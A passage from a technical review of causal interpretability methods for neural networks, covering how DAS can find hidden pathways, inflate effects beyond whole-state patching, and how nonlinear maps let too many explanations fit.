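The GPT-2 result shows that a swap can shift the output through a pathway that carries almost no signal in ordinary runs. The example flips few answers, so it doesn't show that this is a common reason for high IIA. The reply shows that having an unread part, or being called an "illusion", doesn't settle what a subspace represents, but it gives no reason to infer a network's ordinary mechanism from IIA alone. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined the original researchers for the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). There they suggest that the effect is strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset, and they still recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

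### Tests with planted pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that mean-difference swaps, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS can all produce states outside the ordinary range. This often happens because a swap combines values that don't occur together in ordinary states. For example, if states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless if later layers ignore the change and potentially misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, depending on what the experimenter claims.

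In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off to see which successful swaps depended on them. They then trained DAS on residual-stream states. When DAS had to change "he" to "she" or the reverse, the hidden pathways supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of successful swaps, except for one type of pathway designed to keep every neuron within its normal range. Searching in the residual stream therefore doesn't guarantee that a swap avoids inactive pathways, because a hidden pathway can begin after the site of the swap.

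On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest ordinary state was not a useful way to detect successful swaps that relied on a planted pathway. Its AUC was 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A better test limits each later MLP neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the swap's effect disappears. This test had an AUC of at least 0.82 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but usually a much lower one when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

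In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful swaps on subject-verb agreement relied on such neurons at the last token, but only when the researchers barred DAS from using the genuine direction and the main axes of variation. DAS will thus readily use a strong hidden pathway if one exists, but there is little evidence from these models that ordinary searches often find one. The test could have missed pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range.

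### Checking a direction

For a direction u in the neurons of an MLP layer, the diagnostic takes four steps.

1. Split u with the layer's second matrix W. The read part is W⁺Wu, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and the unread part is u minus the read part. For a larger subspace, split every basis vector and make the resulting vectors perpendicular again.
2. Rescale both parts to unit length and swap along each, using the same held-out pairs as for u. The unread part must have no effect, so any change points to an error in the code. If the read part keeps most of u's effect, the swap probably doesn't depend on an inactive pathway.
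3. Project ordinary states onto the two rescaled parts and compare the average gaps between the concept's values. If u follows the real difference between states, the gap along the unread part divided by the gap along the read part should be close to the ratio of their original lengths. A much larger ratio means that the unread part supplies most of the difference. These projections are only correlations, as Wu and colleagues stress, so they can't replace the swaps.
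4. Swap the whole MLP activation between inputs that differ only in the concept. If this does little while u has a large effect, the swap has either activated an inactive pathway or separated two signals that normally cancel. Repeating the search with random MLP weights helps to decide between them, because a similar effect would show that the layer's learned computation isn't needed.

In the residual stream, the first step requires knowing which components read the concept. Even in GPT-2 small, the later attention heads together read every dimension, so using all their matrices would leave no unread part to remove. Using only the name movers' matrices splits the residual-stream direction approximately, and the "unread" part still removed 13.9% of the logit difference, presumably through other components. If those components are unknown, limiting later neurons to their ordinary ranges might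 work instead, though it can miss unusual combinations of values.

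## Learned effects larger than the network's own

Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz concluded that such an excess comes largely from the objective used to train the direction rather than from the network.

Tanyel and Ayvaz used whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no learning. They measured an effect as the change in z, the logit of the source answer minus the logit of the base answer. The total effect T is the change in z when the source input replaces the entire base input. Whole-state patching gives exactly T if it covers every token position of a layer, or the output of the last block at the last token (which they call the readout), because everything after the swap then matches the source run. At most other sites, its effect differs from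 T and is usually smaller, because other positions still hold the base's states. A learned effect is inflated if it exceeds the effect of whole-state patching at the same site.

### When a part exceeds the whole

Let Δ = hₛ − hₓ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit change in each coordinate. A swap along a unit vector u adds (u·Δ)u to the base state. To first order, meaning that z responds linearly to changes of this size,

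effect of u = (w·u)(u·Δ)
effect of the whole state = w·Δ

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the separate effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way.

In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the state changes by (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1), at 45 degrees to it.

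| What the swap replaces | Change in the state | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Value along the change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Value along the gradient, (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Value halfway between them, (0.92, 0.38) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Value perpendicular to halfway, (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, although the base and source have the same value there. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it reverses that shift, so no second mechanism opposing the first is needed to explain it. The halfway direction's larger effect also doesn't mean that it isolates the variable better, since the variable's own direction, (1, 0), has an effect of exactly 1.

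If the gradient were (0, 1), whole-state patching would have no effect, but the halfway direction would still change z by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this inactive pathway, and inflation has the same geometry at smaller angles.

Over many pairs, the average effect of u is uᵀMu, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect that any single direction can have, and the eigenvalues add up to the average effect of the whole state. In the example they are 1.207 and −0.207. If the gradients of all pairs point along one shared readout direction, the largest possible ratio depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average change in the state:

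largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. At the readout, in tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

The AND network fits this formula. Changing its first input moves the state along an axis at 20 degrees, while the gradient points at 45 degrees. A search trained only on the swap from (1, 1) into (0, 1) settles at 32.5 degrees, halfway between the two.

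A single direction can't always match the effect of the whole state. If the state change and the gradient both point along (1, 0) for one pair and along (0, 1) for another, the best single direction has half the average effect of the whole state. In a version of the name task with twenty names, the best direction's effect was below T in every model.

### What the training loss selects

The network and the pairs limit how large the effect can be, and the loss determines which direction training selects. The source run rarely gives its answer a probability close to 1, so cross-entropy, which *MIB* also uses for DAS, keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the swap has matched the source run. One alternative is the squared error (e − T)², which penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Here e is the learned effect on a pair and T is that pair's total effect.

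Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed another alternative, CDAS. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, it keeps the DAS swap but trains it to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. If p′ is the distribution after the swap and pₛ the distribution in the source run, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS(p′, pₛ) = ½KL(p′‖m) + ½KL(pₛ‖m), with m = ½(p′ + pₛ)

where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only if p′ and pₛ are identical, so making the source answer more probable than it was in the source run increases the loss.

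Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the losses on 90 tasks from six published sources, including CausalGym, *RAVEL* and the sentiment templates, and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. This gave 1,168 usable combinations of task and model. For each combination, they trained a single direction at the readout with each loss, starting from the same three random directions, and measured its effect on test pairs. In 1,124 combinations, they found a direction whose effect was significantly above T.

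| Training loss | Effect at the readout |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Above T in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations; median for each model between 1.64T and 3.00T |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median distance of 3.0% from T |
| CDAS | Median for each model between 0.91T and 1.06T; single combinations from −0.15T to 1.95T |

Since only the loss differed, this is strong evidence that the loss causes the excess. The theory also passed a separate test. In the two-answer tasks, the angle θ, measured before any training, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. (This excludes Gemma 2, which limits the size of its logits.)

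Of the 28 combinations in which cross-entropy didn't exceed T, 27 involved grammatical tasks where the base answer was always "ever". The models gave "ever" a probability of only about 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering its logit further would have raised z but hardly changed the cross-entropy, so the training gradient on that logit was small.

Testing on held-out pairs doesn't remove the excess, because a learned direction can push every input in the same way. On *RAVEL* prompts that were not in the training data, cross-entropy still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 combinations where that was possible. With few exceptions, combinations that were above T with one dimension stayed above it when more were added, up to 64.

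IIA can miss the excess effect or make it look like better performance. Two methods that get every pair right have equal IIAs, even when their effects differ by a factor of three. At the readout, the median IIA for each model was 0.96 to 1.00 with cross-entropy, 0.93 to 0.97 with whole-state patching and 0.86 to 0.94 with the squared error. Cross-entropy had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching in about half of the combinations where its effect was inflated. The same inflation might explain why peak IIA in the price study slightly exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy.

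### Inside the network

Before the readout, the reference has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it for 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, at every second layer and every part of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The median excess at those sites was 0.14T.

Whole-state patching at one token might understate the role of a site that works together with another. The researchers therefore also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence and measured what the site added. The DAS effect exceeded the larger of the two whole-state effects at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a positive effect although neither form of whole-state patching had a significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04T), but one in ten was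 at least 0.43T.

Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. An attention head gives each token a weight that depends exponentially on a score. A token with a weight of 1% gets about 50% if its score rises by 4.6. If a is the gradient of that score with respect to the state, whole-state patching changes the score by about a·Δ, while a learned direction can change it by up to

½(a·Δ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖)

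This can be large even when a·Δ is zero. The learned swap can then make the last token attend to a position that would otherwise receive little of its attention.

To measure this, the researchers repeated the swaps with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run. Freezing them removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect. The score's formula was no better than simple measures, such as the size of the state change, at predicting where attention would matter. The first-order theory was also less accurate here than at the readout. It ranked sites by their excess only moderately well, and at 4,894 sites DAS exceeded the predicted maximum.

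A loss aimed at T can still produce effects larger than the network's own, because most sites produce only part of T. With squared error aimed at T, the learned effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09T, compared with 0.11T for cross-entropy. Of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, CDAS had one at 3,720. Only aiming the squared error at the site's own whole-state effect removed most of the excess. A direction trained that way can't be used as independent evidence of how large the effect is, because it was trained to match that size.

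### CausalGym's ranking

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every method's score by the score for whole-state patching, using CausalGym's published tables. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine Pythia sizes. DAS exceeded whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. DAS's lead over the other methods is therefore mostly an effect that patching the whole state doesn't produce. CausalGym's correction for arbitrary answer words also supports this, since the median selectivity of DAS was no higher than that of whole-state patching at seven of the nine sizes.

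They also found that the released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. In 19 of the 29 tasks, the two sentences can differ in token count, and when they do, the code uses the wrong word. They corrected the code and reran those tasks on the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The effect of the mean difference rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state effect to 0.96–0.98, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS still had the largest effect, at 1.9–3.7 times the whole-state effect. The published scores are therefore too low for mean differences and probes on these tasks, but the error doesn't explain why DAS scores highest.

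Whole-state patching better supports CausalGym's account of where information moves. In one task, a sentence beginning "No farmer that" should continue with "any", and one beginning "The farmer that" with "some". In Pythia-1b, the largest whole-state effect moves from the first word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb "has" and finally to the main verb, the same path CausalGym inferred from DAS. But DAS has an effect of 1.1T to 1.4T at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06T. A map based only on DAS would make the first word appear to matter for more layers than it does.

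A score above 100% can also occur by chance. Tigges and colleagues reported that their DAS direction for sentiment reached 109.8% of the total effect in Pythia-1.4b. A rerun with their code gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may not be larger than that of the whole state.

### A check for reporting learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps, each with confidence intervals:

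1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and as an addition to one other part of the sentence, and use the larger value. At the readout, or for all positions of a layer, this value is T.
2. Divide the learned effect by that value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
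3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also repeat the learned swap with attention frozen. For each test pair, the check needs at most five forward passes with a swap and no gradients. It also needs some patching on training pairs to choose the other part of the sentence. The check works for a direction found by any method.

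The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first three sites are in the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The last is in "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are in units of T.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
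| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 |

At "sweet", the network's own effect is as large as the learned one. At "cherished", the learned effect is larger, and almost all of the difference depends on attention. Freezing attention can't change the result at the readout because no attention layers remain at that point.

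This comparison assumes that the source's answer is the right target, as it was in these tasks. It is less suitable when the base and source differ in several variables. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), swapping the whole state pushes the network towards 16, while a correct swap of a + b should give 12. With a source of (4, 5, 3), which has the same c as the base, both targets are 12.

A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the direction is right either. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Whole-state patching also measures only a net effect, so it can't rule out that a site carries two real signals that cancel.

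### Activations outside the normal range

A DAS swap never changes a state by more than the distance between the base and source states, but the result can still lie outside the set of ordinary states. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates always stays within this set only if every combination of the individual values also occurs. If two variables are related, as a city's country and language are, some swaps will produce states outside it.

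For a computation ψ and ordinary states h, they call a divergence v harmless if

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h considered

A change that doesn't affect the final answer can still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer. A divergence is pernicious if it undermines the claim, which can happen when it activates a hidden pathway.

Even a mean difference can do this. In one of their examples, a network assigns a state to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive:

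unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Class B has the states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and all three units are zero for both. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
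| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state plus mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the mean difference changes the class of both B states to A, but the first one changes only through unit 3, which is zero for every ordinary state. Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of the two A states removes the effect. However, no input produces that mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), either, so the loss of the effect there is weak evidence about the ordinary mechanism.

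A test can also miss some effects of the change. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The altered first B state switches to C once the context value exceeds 0.75, while no ordinary state switches below 1. An experimenter who tested only lower context values would see a successful intervention.

Their measurements in real models show that divergence is common, not that earlier conclusions were wrong.

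Steering can move a state much further from the ordinary range than a swap does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, when the examples in its prompt are scrambled. In the two settings they tested, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference between the states for scrambled and correct prompts. Vectors scaled down to that length had little effect. They chose these settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common such large vectors are.

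The same paper describes a test that an edit would fail if it only pushed the model towards one answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to apply a series of moves to a state and write down the state after each move. They edited the activations to change one hidden part of a written state, leaving the text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same size. When they changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match. This is better evidence than a single changed answer, but the test requires a task in which a known operation follows the edited variable.

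### Keeping swaps near ordinary states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they average ordinary states that already have the intended combination of values. After swapping a + b from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3), for example, the target would be the average state c̄ over inputs with a + b = 9 and c = 3, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). This counterfactual latent loss is

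L = ½‖h′ − c̄‖² − ½cos(h′, c̄)

where h′ is the state after the swap. A weight ε controls how much it counts relative to the ordinary DAS loss.

On the price task, small values of ε reduced the distance from ordinary states without lowering IIA. In an artificial ten-class task, the researchers applied the penalty only within the learned subspaces and dropped the DAS loss. The distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes with different spacing. This result is encouraging, but it comes only from small artificial networks.

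The main difficulty is finding the target states. The price dataset contained few suitable inputs, so the researchers had to generate one for each swap. If a combination of values never occurs, there is no ordinary state to aim for. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that a swap can stay close to ordinary states and still use hidden pathways. In Liu and Chen's pronoun experiment, distance from ordinary states was a poor way to detect swaps that used planted pathways.

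Another approach replaces the straight line between two states with a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the states for each answer, such as each day of the week, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving along the curve shifted the model's prediction through neighbouring days. Moving along a straight line made the prediction jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any day. The method requires knowing the concept's values and their order in advance. Since both paths start and end at the same averages, the curve improves only the intermediate steps and has no advantage for a complete swap from one day to another.

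### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it controls | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with whole-state patching | Measures the excess without reducing it | Up to five forward passes per test pair | A wrong direction with an effect of normal size |
| Squared error aimed at T | Excess at the readout | A new training run and somewhat lower IIA | Excess inside the network |
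| Squared error aimed at the site's own effect | Most of the excess at any site | A new training run and whole-state patching on the training pairs | Whether the direction carries the variable |
| CDAS | Most of the excess at the readout | A new training run using the source's full output distribution | Effects at sites the network doesn't use |
| Counterfactual latent loss | Distance from ordinary states | Ordinary inputs with every intended combination of values | Hidden pathways near ordinary states |
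| Fitted curve | Unnatural intermediate states | Known values in a known order, and a fitted curve | Which subspace carries the variable |

Comparison with whole-state patching is the best first step because it takes little compute and works for already published directions. If the size of the effect matters, researchers should retrain the direction with a loss that has a finite target. When only one of several variables should change, the original CDAS has the same limitation as whole-state patching, because its target is the source run's output. In the addition example, the target could instead be the output distribution for (4, 5, 3).

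The counterfactual latent loss addresses a different problem, and neither paper tests whether it also removes inflated effects. A calculation by Tanyel and Ayvaz suggests that restricting the direction would help prevent them. In a 2,048-dimensional state with an angle θ of 80 degrees, the effect of an unrestricted direction can reach 3.38 times the whole-state effect. If the search is limited to the subspace spanned by the average state change and seven random directions, the expected maximum is about 1.03 times the whole-state effect. They didn't test this restriction on a trained model, and it would miss a variable that lies mostly outside the chosen subspace.

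## When too many explanations fit

Even when a subspace has an effect of normal size, keeps states near their ordinary range and reaches an IIA of 100%, a different causal model may fit just as well. Suppose a layer stores a, b and c in three separate neurons and the network outputs their sum. Replacing the values of the first two neurons with those from another input always gives the output that the a + b model predicts. Replacing the last two matches the b + c model, and replacing the first and third matches the a + c model. All three models succeed on every pair of inputs, although the layer computes none of these partial sums.

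### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers explained it in two ways.

The first way was to start with circuits. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still gave the right answers. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, requiring only that the gates' values be consistent with the activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

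The second way starts with an algorithm, as DAS does. The researchers tried every assignment of the algorithm's intermediate gates to groups of neurons and kept those with an IIA of 100%. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas of suitable depth on this network. Both had alignments that reached 100%, for a total of 159.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the counts, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

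These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. If one layer computes a value and the next copies it, the value is in two places, but Méloux and colleagues count the two locations as incompatible explanations. The three partial sums above are also incompatible by their definition, although a single finer model with a, b and c as separate variables accounts for all of them. XOR also has only four inputs apart from the added noise, so there are few cases in which a wrong hypothesis could fail. But none of the alignments used a rotation or a nonlinear map, so restricting the map would not have made the explanation unique.

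Some evidence also comes from language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices an analyst makes when searching for a circuit. It reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so in that case, at least, the alternatives were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

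### How a nonlinear map can supply the answer

The problem gets much worse if the experimenter may recode the activations with any reversible function φ. The general form of a swap is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(hₓ), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(hₛ))

and DAS is the case in which φ is a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small system that illustrates the danger. It solves the equality task, (w = x) = (y = z). It computes the left equality L and the final answer Y directly from the four objects, then outputs Y. No later step uses L, and the system never computes the right equality R.

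One can still recode (L, Y) as (L, R), because R is true exactly when L and Y are equal. Suppose L and Y are both true in the base, so R is true, and L is false in the source. Replacing the base's L with the source's gives (L, R) = (false, true). Converting back makes Y false, because L and R now differ, so the system outputs "false". A causal model that computes both equalities and compares them predicts the same output for this and every other pair. But the comparison happened in the conversion, and the system only copied Y.

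Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a map of this kind exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs have different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate and leave one spare in every layer.
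- The network answers every input correctly.

The second assumption is less demanding than it sounds. The researchers proved that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in models with large vocabularies, though this is apparently rare.

For a single layer, the proof builds the map as follows:

1. Recode the ordinary states so that each coordinate, by itself, identifies the whole state. A single real number has room for this because there are only countably many states.
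2. Assign one coordinate to the variable, for example P = a + b. Its value identifies the input and therefore determines P.
3. Swap that coordinate between two different inputs. The result mixes the codes of two inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run, so the map is free to convert it into any unused state.
4. Work out from the two codes what the algorithm would output, and choose an unused state from which the network gives that output. There are always enough of these, because a small enough change to a state leaves the answer unchanged.

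With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the map for the a + b model converts the mixed codes into a state that produces 12, and the map for the b + c model converts them into one that produces 13. In both cases, the map already contains the answer and the network only outputs it.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the nonlinear representation dilemma. An experimenter who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but allowing every map guarantees success, so the experimenter learns nothing. No principle determines where to set the limit between these extremes.

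### What trained maps achieve

Under the theorem, a map exists, but it may be impossible to find. To test whether they could find one, the researchers ran DAS with reversible neural networks in place of the rotation, which is how they scored above 80% on an untrained network in the equality task.

They also used the name task, with a causal model whose only variable is whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Of four Pythia models, only the two largest (160 and 410 million parameters) had learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained versions of all four. The theorem doesn't cover networks that get the answers wrong, but its construction explains the result. The map itself can supply the answer whenever base and source differ, so only unaltered runs depend on the network's own answers.

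Some alignments could not be learned. For the causal model that stores only the identity of w, nonlinear maps stayed near 50% accuracy. One fitted 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but could not exceed 55% on 1.28 million. The network had kept the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same state, but it gave inputs with the same equalities very similar states. The limited capacity of real maps therefore gives some protection against fitting too many explanations, though it is hard to say how much for a new task.

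Rotations gave more plausible results than nonlinear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. A rotation's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy, though it was sometimes higher, while an eight-layer nonlinear map's IIA was near 100% at every checkpoint. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the intuition.

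The most direct test used networks with a known algorithm. If A, B and C are three equalities, (A and B) or (B and C) always has the same value as B and (A or C). The researchers trained two networks, one for each formula, then tested both formulas on both networks.

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | IIA of the first formula, rotation | IIA of the second formula, rotation | IIA of both, nonlinear map |
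|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | 100% | about 75% | nearly equal |
| B and (A or C) | about 65% | 100% | 100% |

The rotation identified the right algorithm each time, and the nonlinear map could not. However, the training had forced each network to store the variables in fixed neurons, where a rotation was bound to find them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rotations also identify the right algorithm when a network learns its own encoding.

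### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They see no harm in saying that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because an experimenter can still use the map to control the output. But implementation in this sense doesn't explain the network's behavior. People want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and an algorithm helps only if new inputs reach the right variable without a new map.

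They illustrate this with a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really uses the two-equalities algorithm, that algorithm should also work for pairs of arrows. For language models, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

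On this reply, transfer is the deciding test, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports it. When they used different names for training and testing, nonlinear maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained one, the nonlinear map still reached 100%, and the rotation did reasonably well. But new inputs are not always enough. In the equality tasks, every test input consisted of newly drawn random vectors, and nonlinear maps still matched untrained networks and wrong algorithms. A useful transfer test has to change something the map could have relied on, as new names do. It should also include a rival algorithm, which the experiment with new names did not.

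### Simplicity, or several explanations at once

Another response is to prefer the simplest map that works. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, shallower nonlinear maps became sufficient, so researchers can learn something about a network from how complex a map it needs. But if a rotation scores 85% and a two-layer map scores 95%, there is no rule for deciding whether the ten points justify the extra layer. Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier and never settled it.

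Two explanations can also be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. The same is true of the three-neuron layer, where exchanging a and c turns the a + b model into the b + c model without changing the network's output.

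A stricter definition of abstraction might rule out more candidate explanations. Lorenz and Tull propose one that requires each mechanism of the causal model to correspond to its own part of the network, rather than only requiring interventions to give matching results. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this stricter condition.

Another option is to accept several explanations. Some networks do implement more than one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that models trained on modular addition sometimes contain several imperfect copies of an algorithm running in parallel. Méloux and colleagues point out that any explanation that lets us predict or control a network is good enough if that is the goal. This is reasonable for steering, but it doesn't support the claim that a network adds a and b before c. That claim requires ruling out the alternatives, which can be done in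 the three-neuron layer just by swapping a on its own.

### What the linear restriction buys

If φ is linear, every swap has the form

h′ = Πhₛ + (I − Π)hₓ

where Π is a fixed matrix, equal to RRᵀ for a rotation, and I is the identity matrix. The new state is a sum of one part that depends only on the source and another that depends only on the base. Anything that requires combining the two, such as comparing the source's left equality with the base's right equality, has to happen in the network's later layers.

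This blocks the trick with L and Y. Changing the source's L from false to true must change the output to "true" for some bases and to "false" for others. But the system only copies Y, and a linear swap shifts Y in the same direction for every base, so the swap can't succeed on every pair.

The protection holds even when the axes aren't perpendicular, because any invertible linear map gives a swap of this form. This includes the earlier swap that reads sentiment along one direction and writes it along another. An experimenter who suspects that two variables overlap can therefore use such a map instead of a rotation without letting it compute the answer. However, the map has more parameters and can change the state more.

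However, the restriction assumes that each value of a variable adds the same vector to the state, whatever the values of the other variables. One can check this before any search. For the a + b model, one subtracts the average state for inputs with a + b = 5 and c = 3 from the average for a + b = 9 and c = 3, then repeats the subtraction with c = 7. If the two differences are far apart, a linear swap will often produce states that no input produces, and a low IIA would be weak evidence that the network does not compute a + b.

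Researchers more often take the assumption as given. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, justifies its linear comparisons by citing the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues list many variables that others have located with linear maps, including sentiment and syntax, and say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But those studies looked only for linear variables, so finding many of them does not show that nonlinear ones are rare.

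### Circles and other curved features

The two sides describe the same finding, the circle of weekdays, differently. Sutter and colleagues cite it as a nonlinear representation, while Geiger and colleagues cite it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. The second description is more useful for a swap, because swapping the plane that contains the circle moves the whole representation of the day.

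The harder case is a plane in which the angle stores one variable, such as the day, and the distance from the centre stores another, such as the week. Suppose the base is at (2, 0), the source is at (0, 1), and the experimenter wants the source's day with the base's week, which is (0, 2). Swapping the whole plane gives (0, 1), which changes the week as well as the day. No linear swap works for every pair, because the result would have to stay the same when the source's distance doubles.

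Csordás and colleagues (2024) found something similar in small recurrent networks they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction stores the symbol's identity, and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position in the sequence.

Polar coordinates separate angle from distance exactly. They are nonlinear, but they have no free parameters once the experimenter has fixed the plane and its centre, so they can't be fitted to an arbitrary algorithm as a reversible neural network can. An experimenter who commits to a particular shape before the search can therefore use a nonlinear map with little risk. The same map should then fail on an untrained network and succeed on combinations of day and week that were not in its training pairs.

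## How language models represent and add numbers

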